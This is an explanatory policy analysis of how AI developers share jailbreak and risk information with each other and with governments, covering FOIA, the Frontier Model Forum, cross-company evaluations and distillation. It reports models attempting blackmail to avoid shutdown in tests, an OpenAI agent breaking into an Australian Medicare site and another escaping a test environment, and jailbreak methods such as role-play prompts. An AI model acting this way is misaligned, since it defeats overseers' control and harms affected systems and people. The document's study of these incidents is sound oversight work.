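The government can restrict a classified finding to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. The rules are especially strict for nuclear weapons. The government holds that information on their design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government, so in principle a chatbot's answer could be secret.

Companies can't use a contract to permit the sharing of classified information, because only the government can declassify it. If an agency's experts find that company A's model gives accurate answers on a classified subject, they can brief A's cleared staff or write an unclassified warning that A should tighten the model's limits on a broad topic. If A isn't sure that it may repeat the warning to company B, it can ask the agency to tell B directly, but B then has to wait for officials to clear the warning.

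### What happens to information given to a US agency

A company that tells a federal agency about a jailbreak risks having that information made public. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records, including those it received from companies, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. FOIA doesn't cover messages between companies, or between a company and the Frontier Model Forum, because they aren't agency records.

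One exemption covers classified material. For most other findings, a company would rely on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, courts have defined "trade secret" narrowly here, as something used in making a product. The design of A's filter might qualify, but a jailbreak probably wouldn't, so A would have to show that the jailbreak is confidential and commercial.

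In 2019 the US Supreme Court considered a newspaper's request for data on how much individual shops received in food stamps. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies that an assurance can be implied by past practice or given expressly, for example in a notice on a website. A company can therefore protect its secrets fairly easily by getting a written assurance before it sends anything.

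A jailbreak is less certain to count as "commercial" information. Johnstone (2025), in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, wrote for a federal appeals court that information is commercial if someone made it to sell or if it describes trade or profit. The court decided that figures on the sex and race of contractors' employees didn't qualify, but it accepted that records of a product's health and safety do. A report that A's chatbot gives weapons advice looks like such a record, much more so than a general paper on how terrorists might use chatbots.

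Another appeals court treated safety reports from a nuclear industry non-profit as commercial because releasing them could hurt the electricity companies that were its members. By the same reasoning, a warning that the Forum passed to an agency could count as commercial, even though the Forum sells nothing.

The agency must also be able to foresee harm from releasing the record. The Second Circuit (2022) held that this means harm to the interests Exemption 4 protects, which are the submitter's commercial interests. This test suits AI safety poorly because the best reason for withholding a jailbreak is that it could help someone kill people, but the agency has to argue that releasing it would hurt A's business. That argument is weaker once A has fixed the flaw, even though the same prompt may still work on another company's model.

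Agencies normally notify a company before they release its information, and the company should respond to the notice. In the employment case, the Department of Labor released the reports of every contractor that didn't object. It withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected, but the courts then ordered it to release those too.

### Stronger protection, for some information

A 2002 law gives much better protection to information about critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* exempts such information from FOIA and state disclosure laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Submitting it doesn't waive trade secret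 protection. Officials may still use it in criminal investigations and give it to Congress.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* addresses the fear that a warning will be used as evidence against the company that gives it. If company A reports that its model can break into a water company's control systems, a customer who later sues A can't use the report against it. Agencies also can't use the report for unrelated regulation unless both the programme's manager and A agree in writing.

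But to get this protection, A must send the report to the programme office at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), or to an official the programme has designated. It must also mark the report with a set statement and certify that the information isn't normally public. A report sent only to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, gets none of this protection unless the programme has designated someone there. Protection also depends on whether the information fits the definition. Information about a model that can attack a water system fits it well, but information about a jailbreak for growing a pathogen fits it poorly, because it isn't about the security of any particular system.

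Public interest groups objected to these protections from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, they thought FOIA's existing exemptions were sufficient and worried that the ban on using submitted information in civil suits would shield owners. That worry has merit, because if a company knew about a flaw for a year and did nothing, its report to the government may be the best evidence of that. The ban is easier to defend for a company that reports a flaw promptly, but the law treats both companies the same way.

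The 2015 act contains similar safeguards for cyber threat information. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a note by the law firm Hunton, mentions protections on disclosure, privilege and regulatory use. Congress has since extended the act again, but only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks and utilities want it to run until 2035. One obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The act may expire in a week, so a company planning a permanent channel to the government can't rely on it.

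Companies also worry that sharing information will trigger a legal duty to report it. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it has no role in mandatory reporting. That may reassure its members, but a company that is legally required to report an incident must do so whether or not it has also told another company.

### The request for clearer rules

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, Frontier Model Forum director Chris Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share with one another under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted the government to clarify when sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to agencies may become public.

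Agencies could meet much of the second request without a new law. CAISI, for example, could publish a notice promising to keep voluntary safety reports confidential, which would count as an express assurance under the Department of Justice's guidance. Such a notice wouldn't settle whether a jailbreak is commercial information. Congress would also have to act before agencies could protect details on the ground that they are dangerous.

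Export controls are a less familiar obstacle. American rules restrict sending certain technology abroad, and they can treat showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. AI companies employ many foreign citizens and have offices in several countries. If one company sends another a file on a chemical weapons jailbreak, the recipient may have to check the nationality of each engineer who opens it. Most jailbreaks probably aren't controlled technology, but the chatbot's answer might be if it contains real technical detail. This is another reason to leave the answer out of the file.

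### Nine permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 sharing agreement also limits what a recipient may do with information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses. Here is an example of each, with something that would probably fall outside it.

| Permitted use | What B may do with A's information | What B may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Watch for an address that hackers used against A | Tell A's customers about the attack to win them over |
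| Safe development of models | Create variants of a jailbreak and train its model to refuse them | Train its model to be a better chemist |
| Incident response | Plan for the same attack on itself | Plan an advertising campaign around A's troubles |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to its own tests | Compare the two models for a sales brochure |
| Safeguards | Block the jailbreak | Use details of A's filter to make an unrelated product faster |
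| Safety research | Study why the jailbreak works | Study A's unreleased model in order to match it |
| Safety guidance | Tighten its internal rules on releasing models | Bring forward a launch because A has a problem |
| Monitoring and detection | Look for accounts that try the jailbreak | Find out which of its users also pay A |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the flaw | Look for the flaw in A's other products |

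The list of permitted uses covers nearly everything a safety team would want to do inside its own company. It rules out commercial use mainly by omitting it, and most of the descriptions specify that the use must be only for safety or security. These limits also reduce the antitrust risk.

Safety research is the loosest category. Its description covers research that promotes responsible development and supports independent evaluation of both capabilities and safety. Suppose company A warns company B that A's model became much better at hacking after a certain kind of training. B's researchers may study this to learn what to test for, but they will also have learned how to make a model better at hacking. Separating the safety team from the people who train models reduces the problem, but in many companies they work closely together.

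The nine uses on the published list don't include passing a warning on to another developer or a government. Amazon, for example, rents out models made by companies outside the Forum. If Anthropic sent Amazon a jailbreak that also worked on one of those models, Amazon could use the warning to protect its own systems, but the list doesn't clearly allow it to warn the other developer. Anthropic could give permission or send the warnings itself, and the full agreement may cover this, but a recipient who has only the list should ask before passing a warning on.

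### One jailbreak, four versions

Suppose A's testers find a long role-play prompt that gets its chatbot to give accurate advice on turning a pathogen into a weapon. The Forum's tiers don't settle every detail, but a sensible division might be as follows.

| Recipient | Before A fixes the flaw | After A fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's safety team | The full prompt, which models it works on and how often, but not the chatbot's answer | How A fixed it |
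| A government agency's weapons experts | The prompt and the answer, through a secure channel and with a written assurance of confidentiality | Results of new tests |
| A trusted academic | That someone has found a way past a model's biological safeguards, without naming the model or the method | The prompt with the biology removed, on terms that limit copying |
| The public | Nothing about this flaw | That testers found and fixed it, the general kind of attack, and the limits of the tests |

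The rival needs the prompt to test its own model, but it doesn't need A's answer. Its testers can see whether their chatbot starts to give dangerous advice, and each extra copy of the answer gives thieves another chance to steal it.

Read strictly, however, the Frontier Model Forum's brief seems to keep the prompt from B until A has fixed the flaw. It lists other AI developers among the trusted networks, but reserves specific flaws for the more restricted private tier. Ten days after the date on the brief, the Forum announced an agreement whose examples of shareable information begin with jailbreaks. The brief and the agreement are consistent if B counts as someone who needs the prompt to make a decision, which is the brief's test for private disclosure. B passes that test if the prompt might work on its model, and A often can't know this until B tries it.

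The agency is the only recipient that needs the answer, because its experts have to judge whether the advice would help someone build a weapon. A's biologists may think a step is harmless when a weapons specialist knows it is the hard part.

The academic probably gets too little information to do much before the flaw is fixed. That is acceptable for a few weeks, but the problem grows if A is slow, and A decides when the flaw counts as fixed. The brief therefore suggests that specific flaws might be shared with more people after a set period, such as 12 months. A time limit matters most for models that anyone can download, because A can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have. Waiting until every copy is safe would delay sharing indefinitely.

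The public version has little technical value, but it tells customers, journalists and lawmakers that the safeguard failed and lets them ask how long the flaw was there. A company that gives full details to its rivals and nothing to the public, even afterwards, is using information hazards as an excuse to protect its reputation.

### An agreement outsiders can't read

The text of the 2025 agreement is secret. The Forum has published the three categories of information and the nine uses, but outsiders can't check whether these descriptions are complete. They also can't tell how long members must keep information confidential, what happens to a member that misuses it, whether a company that leaves must delete what it received, or whether a member may warn a government about another member's model.

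The last of these matters most, because an agreement that allows such a warning gives governments a second way to get information that one company might prefer to hide. If the agreement forbids such warnings, five companies could know about a dangerous capability in the sixth company's model and be unable to tell anyone, even though the agreement is meant to carry out a pledge to share information with governments.

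There is a reasonable case for some secrecy about the agreement, which may describe secure systems or contact points that attackers could target. Publication would also make later changes harder, because critics would treat each one as a retreat. Plaintiffs' lawyers would search the text for signs of collusion. Companies also don't normally publish their contracts with one another, and some members might have refused to sign a public agreement.

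Most of these reasons support removing parts of the text, not withholding all of it. Contact names and system details could stay private. A clause on how long confidentiality lasts or what a member may tell a government wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and the Forum has already published the permitted uses without any obvious harm. The fear of plaintiffs is more serious while *Buist v. Anthropic* is in court, but a judge could order the companies to produce the agreement if it became relevant. As a compromise, a few independent lawyers could read the whole text and report publicly on whether the Forum describes it accurately.

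## What the companies have told each other

Little is public about what AI companies have told each other. The Frontier Model Forum has described its members' exchanges in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of each other's models, and several companies have shared information about competitors that copy their models. Amazon also warned Anthropic about a jailbreak in June 2026.

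### Notices through the Forum

The earliest exchanges the Frontier Model Forum has described took place before its members signed the 2025 sharing agreement. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models. The Forum briefed members on the main lessons and helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The Forum called this "responsible notification" but gave no dates, so the other companies may have heard about the jailbreaks before everyone else or at the same time. Even a late notice can be useful, since the engineers fixing a model may never read a competitor's research papers. The Forum didn't report whether any company changed its model as a result.

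In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that members had shared the kinds of information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection is more useful than a single prompt because a company can try the whole set on each new model before releasing it.

Forum members also used the agreement to prepare material on *dual-use prompts*, requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a question about how a toxin enters nerve cells might come from a medical student or a poisoner, and a chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't help the student. The material includes guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them.

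The February update contains no counts, dates or named cases. Outsiders can't tell whether members exchanged 10 jailbreaks or 10,000, whether all six companies contributed, or how long a warning took to arrive. The Forum's only statement about what recipients did with the information is that it supported their efforts to make their models safer and more secure. This is probably true, since six companies would know if it weren't, but it would also be true if they had shared very little. None of the update's examples is a dangerous capability that a member discovered in its own model, although the agreement covers such discoveries.

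### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Much more is public about an exchange that OpenAI and Anthropic arranged between themselves. In June and July 2025, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions would have hidden how the model itself responds to them.

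OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 variations, such as a translation into another language or permission to ignore earlier instructions. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini resisted most of them, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the grading software. The Claude models' main weakness was harmful requests phrased as questions about the past.

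In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, which did not allow web searches, the Claude models gave few false answers but refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more mistakes. OpenAI also put the models through 13 simulated situations, 100 times each, to see whether they would misbehave and then lie about it, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

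Anthropic relied more on automated conversations, in which an AI investigator examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. The o3 model did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but it wrongly refused requests in about 4 per cent of extreme cases, against less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

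These results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI had developed almost all of its simulated situations to catch its own smaller models. Anthropic used Claude to score many of the conversations, and the text format Anthropic used may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

It is harder to tell what each company learned that it couldn't have learned alone. Much of what OpenAI gained was confirmation, since by its own account the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its research priorities. Anthropic also tested some behaviour outside OpenAI's usual areas, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing by the organisation it worked for.

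OpenAI probably learned most about its own marking software, which made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of OpenAI's models. The software tended to recognise blunt refusals but miss subtler ones, in which the model steers the user towards something harmless. OpenAI would have had trouble seeing the size of this problem if it had tested only its own models.

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's tests which ways of disguising requests worked best against Claude. It also learned that Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better on one jailbreak test than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, which was surprising because reasoning usually helped. Anthropic could have designed similar tests itself, but it didn't have the ones OpenAI used.

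It isn't clear that either company changed a model because of what the other found. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it attributed that model's greater resistance to misuse partly to a new training method of its own.

The exercise is still a good example of what the pledge was meant to encourage, since each company gave a competitor detailed findings about its safeguards and then published them. But the models were already on the market, so the tests couldn't reveal dangers before release. The arrangement was also fragile. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies described as unrelated.

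### Comparing notes on distillation

American developers have disclosed more about adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of a model on a competitor's outputs, than about any other problem they share.

Three of the companies made accusations in February 2026. On 12 February, Google published its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI sent a House committee a memo about DeepSeek the same day. Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) on 23 February.

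| Accuser | Accused | Reported scale | What the copier wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and operating a computer |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that would satisfy censors |
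| Google | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure reported | Material to train the next version of its R1 model |

The exchanges Anthropic found came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so a single account may look innocent. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some copiers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' prompts with those of unrelated customers.

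Sharing information should help companies detect resellers that spread their accounts across several AI services. Suppose a reseller divides its accounts equally among Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company sees only a third of the activity and may not recognise the pattern, but the companies may be able to connect the accounts if they compare network addresses and payment details.

Anthropic reported that it was passing technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, "industry partners" who had seen the same activity on their own systems helped it confirm who was responsible. This is a rare public example of what a recipient did with shared information, although the partners may have been cloud providers rather than competing developers. Anthropic didn't say how quickly the information was shared. Speed probably matters a great deal, because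 when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In April, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. The report is still the most specific public account of companies sharing information through the Forum since the 2025 agreement, because it identifies the subject and three of the participants.

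The sharing seems to have been limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, said in testimony quoted by Just Security that members were cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

Company A might help company B identify distillation by giving it a list of suspicious network addresses. The two might also agree to counter distillation by demanding identity documents from certain customers or giving suspicious accounts less useful answers. Google and Anthropic have each worked on such defences separately, but if A tightens its checks alone, the copiers can move to B. An agreement on which customers to turn away is much closer to a group boycott than sharing a list of addresses is, so the members' caution is easier to justify for countering distillation than for identifying it.

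Distillation continued after the companies began to cooperate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. In September the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models "aggressively", according to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), published the same month, notes that companies may stop direct attacks fairly easily but have more trouble with copiers who buy conversations from third parties. A list of suspicious accounts won't catch a developer that has never opened an account. None of this proves that the sharing failed, since there might have been more copying without it.

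### Safety, or protecting the product?

The companies can reasonably argue that sharing information about distillation falls under the pledge. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) explains that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A company could copy a model's ability to find flaws in a water supplier's software, then release the copy for anyone to download. The original developer could close an attacker's account, but nobody could cut off an attacker running the copy on a private computer. Such a copy would be one of the "emerging threats" the pledge refers to.

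Distillation may also give defenders less time to prepare. Meserole told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between 4 and 6 months. If so, a hospital or water supplier has less time to fix its software before attackers can download a model that finds the flaws.

Some distillation literally involves getting around a safeguard. Google's Gemini usually shows users a summary of its reasoning, and the campaign in Google's report tried to make it print the full version. But that safeguard mainly protects Google's investment. Google describes distillation as a form of intellectual property theft and says the risk falls on developers and service providers, not typically on average users.

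The commercial explanation also fits what the copiers wanted. Anthropic's list consists mostly of abilities that customers pay for, such as coding, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in its memo of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Anthropic used its findings to argue for restrictions it already supported on exporting advanced chips to China. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of the two companies' wider campaign against open models, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

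Anthropic would almost certainly object to a Chinese developer copying Claude even if the copy preserved every safeguard, because the copy would compete with Claude at a lower price. Commercial interest is enough to explain the sharing. The safety argument could still be right, especially since a model that is good at writing software may also be good at attacking it. An exchange about distillation fairly counts under the pledge when the copy could cause serious harm. But all the participants want to stop the copying, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share information when doing so was against their own interests.

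### Warnings before release

There is no public evidence that any developer has privately warned its competitors about a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model so that they could check theirs.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have been a good occasion for such a warning. According to Meserole, it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. By the end of April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one of the institute's complex simulated attacks. OpenAI was therefore close behind, and an early warning might have helped it decide what to test for.

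Three other Forum members, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so they could see the model's abilities before its general release. This is the closest known example of the warning the pledge seems to call for. But the project's purpose was to help participants repair their own software. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic also advised them to look for the same ability in their own models, or told any of them before the public announcement.

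Meserole's testimony in June discusses Mythos and the Forum's private channel, but it doesn't mention any warning about Mythos through that channel. One may have been given in confidence. Meserole also argued that Mythos followed a long-running trend. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best models would score 87 per cent on a well-known programming test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93 per cent. Competitors may therefore have expected something like it, though they couldn't have learned which attacks to test for from a trend in programming scores.

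The clearest case of one company warning another involves a model that had already been released. Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a team at Amazon found a way to get information from Fable that could be used in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Amazon belongs to the Forum, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it may have had easier ways to reach the company than through the Forum. It isn't clear from the public accounts which channel Amazon used.

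Anthropic probably had no more than two days to deal with the problem privately. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary about the jailbreak. In the calls that followed, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat all of the model's safeguards, according to an earlier Fortune report (2026). It isn't clear whether Anthropic had begun a repair before the government intervened.

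Amazon found the flaw itself, so the case doesn't settle whether the Forum's agreement lets a member tell the government what another member has shared in confidence. The case may still make companies more cautious. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its own model now has to consider that a competitor it warns might discuss the flaw with the Treasury secretary within days.

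## What the companies have told governments

The pledge's paragraph on information sharing does not commit companies to sending governments anything, but the largest developers have given American and British officials early access to their models since 2024. They have been less reliable about telling governments when something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took about 12 weeks to tell the government.

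### Agreements with the testing institutes

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. The institute was to get access to major new models before and after their release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements are voluntary, so the company decides whether and how early to hand over a model, while the institute decides what to test. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, the US institute and its British partner had by then tested two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1.

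Government testers also report their findings to the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session about half the time and pose as the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

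The UK AI Security Institute works in much the same way. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the companies' cooperation, but it chooses its own tests and publishes some of the results.

One of these results, from 1 December 2026, is an example of a government body finding a dangerous capability. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute reported that the two OpenAI models had, without human help, compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was well defended, and the institute had not planted any weaknesses in it. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or less. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

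The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. The institute ran them with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could do the same with the product OpenAI sells. Governments and competitors also need to hear about jailbreaks, because the test shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

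The institute's result supports the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had already given both models. Independent confirmation is valuable because a company's rating of its own product is hard for anyone else to check. But GPT-6.2 Astra was already in use when the report appeared. The institute may have given OpenAI its findings privately before then, while the public and most other governments had to wait for the report.

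Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with CAISI in May 2026, 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. The Guardian article that Meserole cites in his testimony to Congress describes a deal to review models for national security before their public release. xAI never signed the pledge, so the pledge can't fully explain these agreements. Companies have other reasons to cooperate with the government, which buys their products and can restrict their sales. Amazon and Meta signed the pledge and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but neither was part of the 2024 or May 2026 agreements.

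### Review before release

A 2026 executive order added a voluntary government review of new models before release. According to Just Security, the review lasts 30 days. In principle, a developer can decline it and release the model anyway.

In practice, a company might hesitate to decline. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to a group of partners approved by the government. In June, after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic briefly had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that saw this has good reason to let officials test its next model before customers depend on it, but also a reason to be wary of volunteering bad news about a model it has already released.

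| Channel | Who decides what the government sees | When | What the company gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 agreements with the US institute | The company supplies the model and the institute chooses the tests | Before and after release | Findings and suggested improvements |
| Work with the UK institute | The company supplies the model and the institute chooses the tests | Before and after release | Findings, some of which the institute also publishes |
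| May 2026 agreements with CAISI | The company and CAISI, by agreement | Before release | Unclear |
| Executive order | The company, by choosing to take part | A 30-day review before release | Unclear |

Officials use these channels mostly to test models, so they find the dangers they look for in the version they receive. They don't learn what the company's own testers found, or what an agent did during training, unless the company tells them.

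A company can also share risk information with a government informally. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief gives the example of a developer telling an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming findings. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government. Such briefings are the closest match to the pledge's title, but they leave almost no public record, so outsiders can't judge how often they happen.

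### The proposed sharing centre

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to spread warnings about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI. Banking, electricity and other industries have had similar centres for years.

There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the centre had opened. In testimony in June 2026, Meserole listed the channels already in use for the House subcommittee that oversees the department's cybersecurity work. He didn't mention the centre, which is further evidence that it didn't exist then. He also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, saying that building on trusted relationships would be faster. The Forum runs one of those channels and would benefit from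 this advice, but a new centre would have to earn the companies' trust before they told it much.

Even if the centre opens, it may do little to fulfil the pledge. A water company could learn from it that attackers are using a certain model to find faults in pumps, but it was not planned as a place for developers to report their own models' dangerous abilities.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's researchers had asked one of their internal agents to look into public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health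 insurance scheme. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the site.

The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the site's public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The agent also got into three other systems, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

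| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics site |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency |
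| 19 September | By this date, the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises OpenAI publicly and announces a review |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations |

For almost eight of the 12 weeks, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It found out because of a separate incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Sparke Helmore, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*). OpenAI then searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) quotes the security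 researcher Ax Sharma, who thought other organisations should assume they can't see what their agents are doing either, unless they have dedicated monitoring.

The remaining four weeks are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The email it sent after those four weeks was five paragraphs long. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A company may reasonably check its facts before telling a foreign government that it has broken into a website, but the flaw was presumably still open while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else who found it could have used it. A two-line warning would have let Services Australia take the page down.

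OpenAI also sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, which suits a stranger who notices a flaw. It was an odd choice for reporting a break-in by OpenAI's own agent, because the company had better contacts. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's Sam Altman that month and has said that Altman did not mention the breach.

The government also lost some time. Services Australia's staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, a weekend followed, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. OpenAI did not send the notice to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was among the last to hear.

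Albanese called the episode unacceptable but described its direct consequences as minor. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's response to it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, where OpenAI conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government also ordered its departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems. This was sensible, since the agent had exploited a weakness in a government website.

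The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't quickly notify it of cybersecurity incidents. The legislation is due in 2027. For now, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, the recommendations create no new duty, because they only call for officials to consider one.

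### Did OpenAI break a duty?

There are really two issues here, the break-in and the late notice.

It is unclear whether the break-in was illegal, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Hacking offences usually depend on intent, and OpenAI maintains that it didn't intend the break-in. The Guardian reported that the company would not face criminal penalties. One of the review's recommendations is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would close this gap. Prosecutors could then ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, without having to prove intent.

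OpenAI probably broke no law by giving notice late, because no law seems to have required it to give notice. Australia had no general requirement to report AI incidents. Its privacy law requires notice of some data breaches, but that duty falls on the organisation holding the personal data, and the agent apparently took no personal data. California's reporting law was in force, but its definition of an incident almost certainly excludes this one.

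OpenAI didn't break the literal words of the White House pledge either, because it eventually shared the information and the pledge has no deadline. But the pledge's title isn't limited to the American government, and the Biden administration listed Australia among the countries it had consulted on the commitments. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a research task is also a clear case of a dangerous capability.

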